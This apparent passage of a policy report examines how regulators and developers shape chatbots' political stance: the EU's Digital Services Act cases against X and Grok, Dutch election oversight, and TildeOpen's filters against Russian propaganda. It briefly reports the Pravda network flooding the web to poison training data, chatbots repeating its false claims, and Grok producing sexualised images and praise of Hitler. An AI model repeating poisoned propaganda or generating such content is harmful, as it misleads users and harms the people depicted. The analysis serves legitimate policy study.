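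The ministry handles posts on social networks more openly. Five companies have voluntarily agreed to give its reports priority during elections, but they judge each post by their own rules, and the ministry cannot make them remove anything. It reports only threats to the running and integrity of an election and does not comment on matters such as parties' promises. Around the October 2025 election it made two reports, one to X and one to Meta, and published both afterwards. The same practice would suit its contacts with chatbot companies.

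ACM, the Dutch regulator for the Digital Services Act (DSA), also asked very large platforms and search engines to review their own performance in that election and publish a version of the results. All of them responded, although some had not finished their reviews by early March. ChatGPT was not yet a designated search engine. The provincial elections of 17 March 2027 will be the first nationwide Dutch vote after OpenAI's new duties begin.

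### What the Commission alleges about Grok

Grok is part of X, where it writes text, makes images and adds context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). X was already subject to the DSA's strictest rules, so it must assess and reduce the systemic risks that Grok creates on the platform.

The European Commission opened a new investigation into X on 26 January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and minors. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. It may also have added Grok's functions without sending the Commission the special risk assessment that the law requires before such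 a change.

The images made the case unusually strong from the start, and the Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". It also stressed that opening proceedings does not predetermine the outcome, according to The Paypers. If the case takes the usual 18 to 24 months, a decision will come between mid-2027 and early 2028.

On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation of X that it had opened in December 2023. The investigation now covers the recommender systems that choose which posts users see, including X's switch to one based on Grok. *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, quotes the Commission's statement that this part concerns "all systemic risks, as defined in the DSA".

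The 2023 investigation had already led to a fine. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA, on three grounds:

- X sold its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully verifying who was behind the account, so users could mistake the mark for proof of identity.
- Its public archive of advertisements lacked important information, such as an advertisement's content and who had paid for it.
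- It put unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers who were entitled to study its public data.

The last two of the three grounds concern information that outsiders would need to find out whether X treats political views equally. None of the three concerns what people may say on X, although JD Vance, the American vice-president, had said shortly before the decision that the EU was punishing X for not engaging in censorship.

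### Where the X case reaches politics

| Part of the proceedings | Main subject | Could it concern lawful political content? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of December 2025 | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access | No |
| New case on Grok, January 2026 | Illegal content, gender-based violence, well-being, missing risk assessment | Not on the grounds in the Commission's summary |
| Older case, as extended in January 2026 | All systemic risks from recommender systems, including the Grok-based one | Yes |

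The older case can cover lawful political content because the systemic risks listed in the DSA include negative effects on elections and civic discourse. The case had involved politics since 2023, when the Commission also asked whether X's measures against information manipulation worked. Those measures include Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to each other's posts.

The new case on Grok's functions is less likely to involve lawful opinion. Grok's most notorious political posts, which praised Hitler in July 2025, would probably count as illegal content because several EU countries ban such statements. The Commission's stated concerns do not include mildly left- or right-wing answers from Grok.

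The recommender system could affect public debate more than Grok's answers do, because it also reaches users who never ask Grok anything. Those users cannot easily notice that a party's posts have become rarer. Suppose the invented Harbour Party from the earlier examples accounted for 10 percent of the political posts users saw before the switch and 6 percent afterwards. The model might have learned to rank posts expressing the party's ideas lower. Or it might rank insults lower than the old system did, and the party's supporters might post more insults than other users do.

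As with ChatGPT's answers about the party, the Commission could ask whether X had measured such changes and looked for their cause, without deciding how much attention the party deserves. In its January 2026 announcement, the Commission asks whether X assessed and reduced its risks, but does not say what a fair ranking would be.

### How TildeOpen's developers removed propaganda

Public money can influence a model's values before any regulator sees the model. Tilde, a language-technology company in Latvia, built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 languages, to serve smaller European languages that most models handle poorly. EU programmes supported the work and gave Tilde time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

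*TildeOpen LLM* describes two filters against Russian propaganda. One, applied to every language, removed text from web addresses on public blacklists and the developers' own lists. The lists included Russian state outlets whose content the EU has banned from distribution since 2022, websites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked, and the Pravda network, a group of sites that spreads pro-Russian claims in many languages.

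The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they also filtered it by topic. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "missile", "front" and "brigade". They sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This deleted about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

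The model's final training data contained 77.5 billion tokens of Russian. If the deleted documents were of average length, the developers removed roughly 4 billion tokens, more than all the original Macedonian text they used.

Some invented documents show how the two filters differ.

| Document in Russian | Filter by source | Filter by topic |
|---|---|---|
| A banned state outlet's claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre | Removes it | Not needed |
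| The same claim on a private blog | Keeps it | Probably removes it |
| An exiled newspaper's investigation of the massacre | Keeps it | Probably removes it |
| A banned state outlet's soup recipe | Removes it | Not needed |
| A soup recipe on a private blog | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The topic filter does not check which side a document takes, so it can delete the work of Russian journalists who went into exile to report on the war. It could also delete a Russian family's memoir of Stalin's camps because the memoir is about history.

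### The developers' reasons

Tilde's team says the source filter is needed because of deliberate attempts to influence language models. The Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into models' training data than to reach human readers. The team cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The Western chatbots did much better in Samokhodskyi's later test, which used only seven well-known claims about the war.

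The team also writes that complying with the bans is a legal obligation and "not a research decision or an editorial choice". This is reasonable for outlets under EU sanctions, though it is debatable whether training a model on old articles counts as distributing them. It does not explain the blacklists that Tilde drew up itself.

The developers justify the topic filter by arguing that Russian speech laws suppress every view but the state's. Publicly opposing the war, for example, can lead to up to 15 years in prison. They contrast this with their other languages, in which people can publish a variety of views.

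Waight and colleagues' findings on state media support the worry. But they compared 37 countries and found the pattern in more than one, which weakens the contrast between Russian and other languages. TildeOpen was trained on 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish, and Turkey has prosecuted many journalists. If legal pressure on the press justifies a topic filter for Russian, the developers should at least have examined their Turkish data in the same way.

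### Whether the filters set a stance

Removing the text gives the model a political direction, even though nobody wrote an answer for it to learn. If someone asks TildeOpen in Russian who is responsible for the war, the model has to rely more on what it learned in other languages, such as Ukrainian, Polish and English. Its answer will probably be less favourable to the Kremlin and, on questions such as Bucha, more accurate.

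The source filter is easy to defend because a state produced much of the propaganda to mislead, and leaving it in would have been a worse choice. The topic filter is harder to defend because it excludes the Kremlin's critics as well as its propagandists. Tilde could have kept the exiled media by listing trusted Russian-language sources. That would have taken more work but been more consistent with its argument about free expression.

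A Russian developer could describe a filter against Western text in much the same words, claiming that foreign media are one-sided about Russia. The best reply is that Tilde can point to criminal penalties for expressing the opposite view, which anyone can check. A developer who consistently filtered on that basis would filter some languages more than others without having to decide which opinions are right.

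The developers acknowledge that strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuances found in places such as forums. They have not tested the model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still repeat Russian propaganda. They also could not afford to train a second copy without the filters for comparison, so nobody knows how much the filters changed the model's answers. Training two much smaller models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, would give a cheap first estimate.

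The EU's role was indirect. Its sanctions determined part of the blacklist, but the developers present the topic filter as their own decision. The paper carries the usual disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect those of the EU.

### "European values" as a promise

OpenEuroLLM, another publicly funded project, makes a broader promise. The group of some twenty universities, companies and computing centres began work in February 2025 with about €20 million from the EU. It announced that developing its models within Europe's regulatory framework would ensure that they align with European values. On this account, values come from following the law, for example on copyright, privacy and transparency, which gives little guidance on how a model should answer a question about abortion or immigration.

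The Treaty on European Union lists the EU's values as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities. These are about as abstract as the values in Russia's Decree 809, which also mentions dignity and human rights. Anyone writing a test based on either list would have a lot of discretion. Such values can become more specific, as when Tilde's paper defends removing Russian text on LGBT subjects by pointing out that EU law protects people from discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation.

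The Dutch government may go further than a promise. In July 2026 Heerma told parliament that he was studying how to better anchor "democratic values" in AI applications, with help from experts and the data protection authority (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). He mentioned both risks, such as manipulation, and opportunities for better public debate and wider participation.

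A rule that voting aids must disclose their sources and include every party on the ballot would serve democracy without favouring anyone, but a rule that chatbots must defend democracy when users criticise it would be a values requirement, even if most Dutch voters agreed with it. The EU would face the same choice if it made its grants for language models depend on a benchmark of European values, because somebody would have to write the reference answers.
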